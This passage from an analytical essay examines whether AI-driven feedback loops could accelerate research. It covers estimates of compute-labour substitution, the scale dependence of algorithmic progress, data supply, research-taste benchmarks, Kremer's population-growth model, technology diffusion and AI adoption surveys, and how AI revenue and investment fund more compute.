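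These conditions describe the loop's long-run behavior, which can mislead. The table shows that when σ is 0.9, compute eventually becomes a bottleneck, but research effort can first rise several hundredfold, whereas when σ is 0.5 the bottleneck takes effect almost at once.

### Two estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, this would suggest that compute can replace labour. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, pay, compute use and the price of renting chips.

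They measured compute in two ways. The first, the amount of computation, gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second, the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, gave a σ of −0.10. Models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than pay, even though each unit of computation got cheaper. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is worth nothing without more experiments.

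The estimate near zero depends on a doubtful assumption. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong.

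Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure for OpenAI in 2024, with experiments taking about 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs only 10 percent. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

The high estimate of σ is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way. The difference matters well before research effort reaches any limit. With 100 times the labour and the same compute, effort would rise about 7-fold at the lower value instead of 35-fold. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right. The data also contain no year in which a company's labour grew 100-fold while its compute stayed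 the same, so even a precise estimate of σ would have to be extrapolated to that case.

The two versions differ on how much a laboratory can learn about a large model from a small experiment. If a laboratory can extrapolate reliably from tests a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu show that this does not change their conclusions if the factor of a thousand stays fixed. But if AI got steadily better at extrapolating, a laboratory could keep increasing the number of useful experiments it runs without more chips.

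### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Researchers can't always tell from a small test how good an algorithm will be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the sources of the gains measured by one of the most widely used estimates of software progress. According to that estimate, the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

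They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Most of the individual changes saved less than half the computation. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, an older design for processing text, to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. This is less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains, because some improvements overlap. Published estimates for changes they did not test, such as better data, bring the total to about 76, which leaves a gap of almost 300-fold.

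Most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency comes from changes that help more at larger scale. A modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to an early Transformer alone improved efficiency 352-fold. The Chinchilla rule, which led developers to increase training data in step with model size instead of putting most of their extra computation into bigger models, multiplied that gain by another 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers can account for at 2023 budgets.

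The largest model had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, so the extrapolation is long. Few researchers have studied how best to train LSTMs at scale, and better settings might narrow the gap. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the crucial measurement by 25 percent in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the explained gain.

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would lose the extra gain that each past increase in computation brought from the same idea, such as the Transformer. It would still keep the Transformer's full advantage at the scale it had already reached, and it could find a new design that worked better at that scale. Developers also chose their algorithms when they expected budgets to keep growing. With fixed budgets, they would have had more reason to look for algorithms that did well at their current scale, so the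 historical record may understate what they could have found.

Gundlach and colleagues also warn that scarce compute makes good algorithms harder to discover, because an algorithm that does better in a large test might even do worse in a small one. Chinchilla illustrates the problem, since the old and new scaling rules gave similar results at the model sizes researchers first tested and diverged only in larger models. The Transformer's advantage was easier to detect because it produced a gain of almost eightfold even in a tiny model.

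This evidence gives some support to both participants in the 2008 debate. Two large ideas produced most of the gains, as Yudkowsky expected, rather than thousands of small ones. But researchers published both ideas, so competitors could copy them, and much of the ideas' value came from chips that the laboratories had to buy.

### The supply of data

AI developers could run short of internet text before they run short of chips. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of this text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Human experts may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

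Better algorithms can partly make up for limited data. Cunningham and colleagues cite researchers who argue that most algorithmic progress lets a developer get more out of the same data, in which case data would not become a bottleneck, though others they cite disagree. Choosing data more carefully also helps, but perhaps not enough to sustain a feedback loop. In one large comparison that Gundlach and colleagues discuss, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, while a new dataset from the researchers who ran the comparison reportedly gave a tenfold gain.

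Developers already have another source of training data in mathematics and coding. A model attempts a problem, a computer checks the answer, and the model learns from the result. This method suits AI research well because an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. It suits biology much less because checking an answer may require a slow, noisy and expensive laboratory experiment.

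If this difference persists, AI could quickly get better at improving algorithms while improving more slowly at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. A shortage of data about the outside world would then keep much of the acceleration from reaching the rest of the economy, without stopping the laboratory loop.

### Choosing better experiments

A laboratory that can't run more experiments can try to choose better ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems do this. Researchers use "taste" to mean the judgment involved in picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. *TasteVal* covers the last two.

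The test consists of eight tasks from AI research, in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The person or model being tested only describes experiments and reads the reports. A separate AI system, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiments, so that the comparison does not depend on coding skill. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

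The main measure is a compute multiplier, which compares the chip time an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95 percent range from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

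In the earlier formula, with σ at 0.5 and 100 times the labour, research effort reached only 1.98. If better choices make the same chips 2.3 times as productive, it rises to about 4.5. Compute is still the bottleneck, but the limit it sets rises for as long as the choices improve.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested directly whether more reasoning reduces the amount of experimentation needed. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or the experiment had finished. The model began to predict results and set rules for stopping bad experiments early. It needed about 28 percent less chip time to do equally well, although the uncertainty range includes no saving, and total costs rose by 53 percent. In a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, the extra reasoning would take computing power away from other work.

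The final scores, regardless of how much compute a model used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Models have become much quicker at getting good results, but the best results they can reach within the budget are improving at the same pace as before.

The tasks are also easier than much of the research at a leading company. A single chip is enough, scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and progress is easy to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by half or slightly more, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. They also labelled 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so this doesn't show that people are more inventive under these conditions.

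Picking the right problem may be harder for AI than designing the experiment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. They estimated that experienced researchers agreed with one another 77 percent of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

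Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model in which better research taste can speed up AI research even if the supply of chips is fixed. Assuming that all parts of taste improve as fast as the measured ones, the share of simulations in which taste alone led to a singularity rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast.

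Their trend also changes the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which left out improvements in taste. In that calculation, each point on the Epoch index has to raise research effort by about 15 percent when r is 1. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points, so each point makes experimental compute about 15 percent more productive. If a fully automated laboratory spends half its budget on experiments and half on running AI researchers, and each point is worth 20 percent more AI labour, effort rises by about 17.5 percent per point, which is above the 15 percent required. At the slow end of the uncertainty range, where the multiplier doubles every 8.8 points, effort rises by only about 14 percent per point, which is slightly too little.

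The result also depends on full automation. Jaffe and Sherburn find that if a third of the research budget still goes to human researchers, the loop can't sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30 percent. OpenAI's experiments probably took around 60 percent of its research budget in 2024, assuming compute was two-thirds of that budget and 90 percent of the compute went to experiments. With that split, each point would raise research effort by at most about 11 percent.

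## How technology that spreads through a population feeds back into research

For most of history, the only way to get more researchers was to feed more people. Better crops and tools let the same land support a larger population, and some of the extra people improved crops and tools further. In another slow loop, people adopt an invention, rearrange their work around it and produce more, and some of the extra output pays for research.

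### More people, more ideas

Ord's example of a slow loop that sped up comes from the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model from three assumptions. The first concerns output:

Y = A × N^α

Y is output, A is technology and N is the number of people working a fixed amount of land. Each extra worker adds less output than the last, so α (alpha) is below 1. Income per person, Y/N, therefore falls as the population grows, unless technology improves.

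Kremer took his second assumption from Thomas Malthus. The population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below, so income returns to that level. Better technology therefore leads to more people instead of richer people. Population N is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), where A is the level of technology and 1 − α is land's share of output. Kremer thought that share might be one-third at most. At one-third, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people.

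The third assumption is that every person has the same chance of inventing something:

growth rate of A = δ × N

An invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million, and one person's use of an idea doesn't use it up. A population with twice as many potential inventors therefore improves its technology twice as fast. Putting the three assumptions together gives

growth rate of N = (δ / (1−α)) × N

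When the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. This is the growth equation with p = 2, as in Solomonoff's model of computers, and it leads to a singularity.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from 1,000,000 BC to 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth a year. The table compares that rule with his population data.

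| Year | Population | Yearly growth according to the rule | Yearly growth in the data, until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.002% | 0.005% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 2.33% | 1.81% |

In these rows, the rule stays within about a factor of two of the data while the population grows 750-fold, then starts to fail. At 8 billion people, it gives growth of more than 4 percent a year, about four times the actual rate. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a similar curve and announced, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

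Kremer's other test compared places that had lost contact with one another. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the Old World. The larger places started with more people, so their technology should have improved faster. In 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania's few thousand inhabitants lacked even the boomerang and fire-making. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

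If population had no effect on technology, the chance that all five places would rank in order of land area would be 1 in 120. That figure overstates the evidence, because the places also differed in climate, crops and animals. The model's exact numbers are also poor. When Kremer fitted it to the Old World, it gave the Americas about a sixth of their actual density.

### How directly food became research

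The near-zero pass-through given earlier for better bread applies to a rich country today. Pass-through was much higher when food limited the population. If 1 percent better technology supports 3 percent more people, and a fixed share of people invent things, pass-through is 3. That is at least five times the estimates for AI laboratories up to spring 2026.

Kremer also worked out a version in which ideas can get harder to find. In the notation of the Jones equation, the growth rate of the population is then proportional to N^(λ − β(1−α)). This rate rises with population if r is above 1 − α, which is the condition r × m > 1 with a pass-through m of 1/(1−α). If land's share is one-third, r only has to be above one-third for growth to accelerate, whereas it has to be above 1 in a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips.

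The loop was therefore strong but extremely slow. When the world had 4 million people, the population took thousands of years to double.

### How rising incomes broke the population loop

The loop depended on people having enough children to use up every gain in output. In the model, technology improves faster as the population grows, but the population can only grow so fast. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, the population has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep income per person constant. If it grows by only 2 percent, income per person rises by a third of a percent a year.

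At first, higher incomes raised population growth further. But above a certain income, people have fewer children. Kremer gives several explanations, including that parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time raising children, and that parents invest more in each child's education. The acceleration therefore raised incomes to a level where it could no longer continue. Prosperity caused the recent fall in population growth, while earlier dips came from disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol invasions.

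Birth rates have since fallen further than the model required. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, cites United Nations figures of 1.8 children per woman in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain, all below the slightly more than two a population needs to replace itself. In rich countries, pass-through along this route has therefore fallen from about 3 to zero or below.

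Jones (the economist behind the 1995 equation) calculated what happens if the population shrinks by a constant percentage η (eta) each year and research effort shrinks with it. If technology now improves at a rate g, its final level, as a multiple of today's, is

(1 + β × g / (λ × η))^(1/β)

If technology initially grows 1 percent a year while the number of researchers shrinks 1 percent a year, technology eventually stops improving. Its final level depends on λ, which measures how strongly research output responds to the number of researchers, and β, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With λ at 1 and β at 3, technology levels off at about 1.6 times today's level and makes half of that gain in about 49 years. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2, it levels off at about 1.9 times today's level and makes half of that gain in about 73 years. Even if ideas never became harder to find,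 with λ at 1 technology would end up only 2.7 times as good as today.

A shrinking country can move more of its people into research, so this isn't a forecast for the whole economy. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. Income per person still grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year over the same period, with no lasting slowdown.

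### How well the long-run data support the pattern

Most of Kremer's population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane (2021) argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that the atlas's numbers for years before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries. The atlas gives 35 percent of countries exactly the same growth from AD 1 to 1000. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for AD 1 partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they expected.

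Kremer partly answered this objection. Guesses that follow an exponential curve have a constant growth rate, so they would hide the pattern he was looking for rather than create it. That is a fair point, but guesses are still weaker evidence than measurements.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined several other datasets, including recent archaeological ones, and found very little support for steady acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. He traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration.

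Garfinkel also found that the model may stop accelerating if one of its parameters comes from recent data. The model accelerates only if r × m, where m is the pass-through, is greater than 1. Bloom and colleagues estimate that r is 0.32 for the US economy. With a pass-through of 3, r × m is 0.96, just under the threshold. But if land's share of output was only one-tenth, which Kremer also considered, pass-through would be 10 and r × m would be 3.2. Whether the model accelerates therefore depends on land's share of output in societies that left few records.

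One detailed reply to Garfinkel accepted that the data from AD 1 to 1500 are unreliable. It argued, however, that a model that divides history into separate eras of steady growth needs more parameters and fits the best-documented period, since 1500, very badly.

Roodman modeled world output since 10,000 BC as a growth process with random shocks. In his preferred estimate, each doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by about 46 percent. Most of the historical figures fall close to the middle of the model's predicted range. The median date at which output becomes infinite in the model is 2047, and the chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69. That near-certainty comes from the form of the equation, not from the data. Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and he allows that it could collapse as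 well as take off.

AI Impacts argued against Good that feedback loops rarely become the main force, but it may have found an exception in the history of economic growth. Its *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the world economy and population. Growth clearly sped up over ten thousand years, probably in part because more people had more ideas. The data are too poor to show whether it sped up smoothly, so they only weakly support extending any curve into the future.

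### The S-shaped curve of adoption

Technology can also feed back into research without adding any people, by spreading among those already alive. New technologies often spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The simplest equation for this is the logistic curve:

dS/dt = q × S × (1 − S)

S is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology, and q sets how fast it spreads. Growth is slow at first, when S is small and potential users have few people to learn from. It slows again near the end, when 1 − S is small and few people are left to persuade. Adoption is fastest when half of the potential users have the technology.

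In this equation, the ratio of users to non-users, S/(1−S), grows by the same percentage every year. Suppose that 1 percent of firms use a new machine and that this ratio rises by 50 percent a year.

| Year | Share of firms using the machine | Added in the previous five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | |
| 5 | 7% | 6 points |
| 10 | 37% | 30 points |
| 15 | 82% | 45 points |
| 20 | 97% | 15 points |

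In the first five years, the number of users grows by about 48 percent a year and looks exponential. Between years 15 and 20 it grows by less than 4 percent a year, although the machine and its users haven't changed. Ord points out that an exponential curve often turns out to be the beginning of an S-curve. Adoption can therefore speed up research for a while, but one technology can't keep doing so unless its users also create something new to adopt.

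In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag varied widely and was shorter for newer technologies.

### Why electric motors took forty years

Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, explained why a technology can be in use for decades before it raises productivity. He was responding to a puzzle that the economist Robert Solow had described in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Fortune).

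The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories, and they took roughly another twenty years to reach half. Manufacturing productivity did not jump until the 1920s.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts along the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Factories could then spread out on one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work and switch off the ones they weren't using. That required new buildings, and few owners wanted to tear down the old ones while they were still profitable. Engineers and architects also had to learn how to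 design the new kind of factory.

David's case helps to separate the steps between an invention and more research:

- **From invention to first use.** This took decades in the past, because people had to build power lines, roads or machines first. Software can reach users in days.
- **From use to reorganisation.** This was the slowest step for electric motors. It requires new buildings, skills and routines, and firms often wait until the old equipment wears out.
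- **From reorganisation to higher output.** This step is often weak. If a technology accounts for 5 percent of a firm's costs, making it 10 percent cheaper lowers total costs by only about 0.5 percent. Reorganisation can make the step stronger by improving the other 95 percent as well.
- **From higher output to more research.** This is fairly quick and not weak. If research budgets remain the same share of output, 1 percent more output pays for 1 percent more research.

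Improvements in a widely used technology may add little to research effort through economic growth. Suppose that half of all firms use the technology and that it makes up 5 percent of their costs. A 1 percent improvement then raises total output by about 0.025 percent and research effort by the same percentage, a pass-through of 0.025. This estimate leaves out ideas that users send directly to the technology's makers, which can arrive much sooner than any gain in output.

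In *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate, the economist Matt Clancy observes that US income per person has grown by around 2 percent a year for more than a century. Electricity, modern chemistry and computers all spread in that time without visibly changing the rate. Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher on AI and growth, replies that none of these technologies could replace human workers in general, so none added to the number of people having ideas. On that explanation, AI would be different only if it could do most human work.

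### How far AI has spread

Surveys of AI use give very different numbers because they ask different people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports on a survey of US businesses, most of which are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses the same survey but also gives larger firms more weight. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) includes a survey of individuals. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). The highest figure comes from a Goldman Sachs survey described in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Its respondents had been through the bank's own business programme, so they are not typical.

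| Who | When | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| US businesses, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US individuals, generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% | Allen |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
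| Small businesses from the Goldman Sachs programme | August 2026 | 86% | The Tribune |

Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and since November 2025 it has asked about "any of its business functions". Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reports an employment-weighted share of 11 percent under the old wording. Under the new wording, the share was 32 percent within about two months. Hardly any of that jump can be new adoption, so the two series can't be plotted as one curve.

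At the turn of the year, 18 percent of US firms used AI, and firms' survey answers implied 22 percent six months later. If adoption follows a logistic curve at that pace, half of all firms would use AI around the end of 2028 and 90 percent in 2033. This is a rough estimate from a short new series, and it may be too optimistic. Firms accurately forecast their AI use for the first half of 2025, but more than 20 percent expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, and the actual share through early May was 17 to 20 percent.

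Use is also shallow in many firms. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 15 percent of the businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of about 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI made them twice as fast in those hours, they would get less than 4 percent more work done in a 40-hour week.

Unsurprisingly, the effects so far are small. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that more than 90 percent of executives saw no effect from AI on employment over the previous three years, and 89 percent saw none on productivity. The average gain in productivity was 0.29 percent. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent. Employees expected it to increase employment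 by 0.5 percent.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, likewise found little evidence of near-term job losses overall, though larger companies expected to cut staff and smaller ones expected modest hiring. Yotzov and colleagues finished their fieldwork in January 2026, so their results don't cover the more capable systems released since.

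The forecasts give a rough idea of how weak this loop is for now. Algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year. If that continued for three years, making them 27 times as efficient, and raised output by 0.8 percent, each 1 percent of extra efficiency would add about 0.0024 percent to output. If research kept a constant share of output, pass-through would also be 0.0024. The lowest estimate for the laboratory loop in an earlier section, 0.14, is more than 50 times as high.

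The comparison understates the economy-wide loop, because three years is too short for the kind of reorganisation David described. It also counts only research that grows with the whole economy, and leaves out the money AI companies earn and spend on their own research. But only a very large error would close a gap of this size.

### Whether the laboratory has to wait for the rest of the economy

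In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that AI affects the world only when people adopt it, and that adoption can't go faster than people, organisations and institutions change. They expect adoption to be slower still in areas where mistakes can do serious harm, such as medicine, because users have to establish that a system is safe.

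They also argue that much of the knowledge an AI system needs comes only from using it in the real world. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, could demonstrate impressive drives early on, but making the cars reliable took many years of driving on real roads, and companies could expand only as the safety record allowed. If AI in general works this way, the outside world limits how fast AI can improve as well as how fast it spreads.

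The first part of this case is strong and fits the surveys well, but the second part is open to an objection. In Cunningham and colleagues' graph, the core feedback loop does not pass through economic output. Extra output affects the loop only if it pays for chips or data. AI research can therefore speed up while hospitals and factories hardly change.

A laboratory still has to adopt AI, but this is unusually easy because it makes the tool, its staff know how to use it, and it needs no regulator's permission to let an agent run an experiment. At Anthropic, the share of AI research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. The share of US businesses using AI at all stayed between 17 and 20 percent in the months up to May. These are different measures, but they show how much shorter the delay can be inside a single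 company.

An AI laboratory still faces David's problem to some extent. Human code review became the constraint at Anthropic because the company had organised its work for a time when code was slow to write. An AI company can probably reorganise in months, where factory owners took decades, but each new AI capability may force it to reorganise again.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about learning from use is harder to answer. It makes the narrow acceleration described earlier more likely, in which AI research speeds up while abilities that need outside experience, such as driving safely in snow, lag behind. If AI research turned out to need those abilities, it would have to wait for that experience too.

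Customers also fund research long before they reorganise their work around AI. A firm pays for AI from the month it subscribes, whether or not its productivity ever rises.

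## How AI earnings and investment pay for more AI

Revenue from those subscriptions can start another feedback loop. An AI company spends it on chips, training data and staff to build better models, which bring in more revenue. Unlike the laboratory loop, which runs on a fixed stock of chips, this investment loop adds to the stock.

In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Benjamin Todd describes what happens in this loop when an AI company doubles its chips. The company can run twice as many copies of its model for customers, which might bring in nearly twice the revenue. It also has twice as much compute for training, so each copy is more capable and customers pay more for its work. Todd reports that leading AI companies have increased their computing power three- to fourfold a year while their revenue grew four- to fivefold. These figures are weaker evidence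 for the loop than they look, because extra chips explain only part of the extra revenue. Algorithms also improved over the same years, and many people tried AI for the first time. Todd considers the evidence for this loop stronger than the evidence for the laboratory loop, though he expects it to take years where the laboratory loop might take months.

Customers also keep much of the benefit. A report collected in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If prices followed costs, a company selling the same amount of the same model would lose more than 90 percent of its revenue in a year. Revenue has still grown because customers buy far more AI work and move to better models. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), businesses that were paying Anthropic in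 the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later.

### One company's revenue and a country's output

Cunningham and colleagues say the "output" in this loop can mean either a country's GDP (the value of everything it produces) or the revenue of a single AI company. A company can multiply its revenue while GDP hardly changes, and it can buy more chips without raising their price much. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the loop already operates at the company level.

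Their equations also imply that, if investment in compute rises in step with output, the investment loop accelerates by itself once each point on the Epoch index raises output by more than about 15 percent. The threshold is the same for the laboratory loop when r is 1. Because the laboratory loop adds to the investment loop, the two together can accelerate even if the investment loop is below its threshold.

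The table roughly estimates how close the loop's strength comes to the threshold of 1. It assumes that leading models gain 4.6 points every three months, the pace implied by Jaffe and Sherburn's trend since December 2025. The loop's strength is the gain in output per point, expressed as a continuous growth rate, multiplied by 6.5, the elasticity from compute to capability.

| What counts as output | Growth | Gain per point | Strength of the loop |
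|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, first to second quarter of 2026 | 2.5-fold | 20% | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's revenue, second to third quarter of 2026 | 1.5-fold | 8% | 0.5 |
| Revenue of the whole AI industry, year to October 2026 | 4.2-fold | 8% | 0.5 |
| Output of firms, as executives expect over three years | 0.8% | 0.015% | 0.001 |

Anthropic's quarterly revenues of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17 billion come from Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Industry revenue reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October. The last row uses the survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues.

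These strengths are probably too high because they are calculated as if better models caused all of the growth, when some of it came from new users and customers switching between companies. A single quarter's figure is also unreliable, since Anthropic's loop passed the threshold in one quarter and reached only half of it in the next. But errors like these can't explain why the loop in the last row is about 500 times weaker than the one in the row above. For now, the investment loop runs through the budgets of AI companies and hardly at all through the wider economy.

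### Money that arrives before the revenue

AI companies can spend money before they earn it. Cunningham and colleagues note that most of the money the companies spend comes from investors who expect future profits, which can shorten a round of the loop considerably.

Suppose each round of spending triples a company's revenue. Building a data centre and training a model take one year, and collecting the revenue takes another. A company that funds each round only from past revenue completes one every two years, so its revenue grows about 1.7-fold a year. If investors pay at the start, the company can start building the next data centre while customers are still paying for the last one. It then triples its revenue every year with the same chips and models.

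AI companies now raise much more from investors than they take in as revenue. In the first three quarters of 2026, Anthropic raised $95 billion and OpenAI raised $122 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic then raised more than $100 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, or about six times its third-quarter revenue. Its purchase and lease contracts, mostly for computing capacity, came to $895 billion, roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can honour them only if it keeps growing quickly.

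The large technology companies that build most of the data centres have also begun to rely on outside money. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 118 percent more than a year earlier. All except Microsoft spent more than their operations brought in.

Investors' expectations can weaken the loop as quickly as they strengthen it. If investors lose confidence, spending on chips can fall while revenue is still rising. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest round and got $11 billion, even though The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue had reached $50 billion. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

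Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics thinks the present level of investment would need about $2 trillion a year in AI revenue by the early 2030s. He calls reaching that figure very unlikely in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026). Revenue would have to grow by about 50 percent a year from $345 billion to get there by early 2031. That is far slower than the recent fourfold growth, so the target seems less remote than Brown suggests. But few industries that large have grown so fast for so long, and some of the $345 billion may be payments from one AI company to another.

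### What the money buys

Money strengthens the feedback loop only once it is spent on chips, and chip supply has been growing more slowly than revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold, doubling in less than five months. Epoch AI saw some signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant and might reflect a pause between two generations of Nvidia chips.

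The five technology companies' spending rose 2.2-fold over a year, nearly as much as new capacity, which grew 2.5-fold. The two figures cover different buyers, but they suggest that most of the extra capacity came from higher spending, not cheaper chips. Because the whole industry was buying more at once, some parts also became more expensive. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports higher prices for direct inputs to data centres, such as memory chips.

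Newer chips run AI agents much better than their peak calculating speed suggests, because agents need a lot of fast memory. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) (roughly "Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year"), an account of another Epoch AI estimate, compares all the AI chips sold by mid-2025 with all those sold by mid-2026. Their total capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold, while their total peak speed rose 2.6-fold. The larger figure is more relevant to a laboratory whose research staff are increasingly agents.

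Epoch AI expects the gains from newer chips to slow. In its model, replacing Nvidia's H200 chip with the GB300 gives eight times the capacity for running AI agents, and the next generation gives only about 2.2 times more. These estimates may be optimistic, since a GB300 running one real AI system reached about half the predicted speed.

### The limit set by national output

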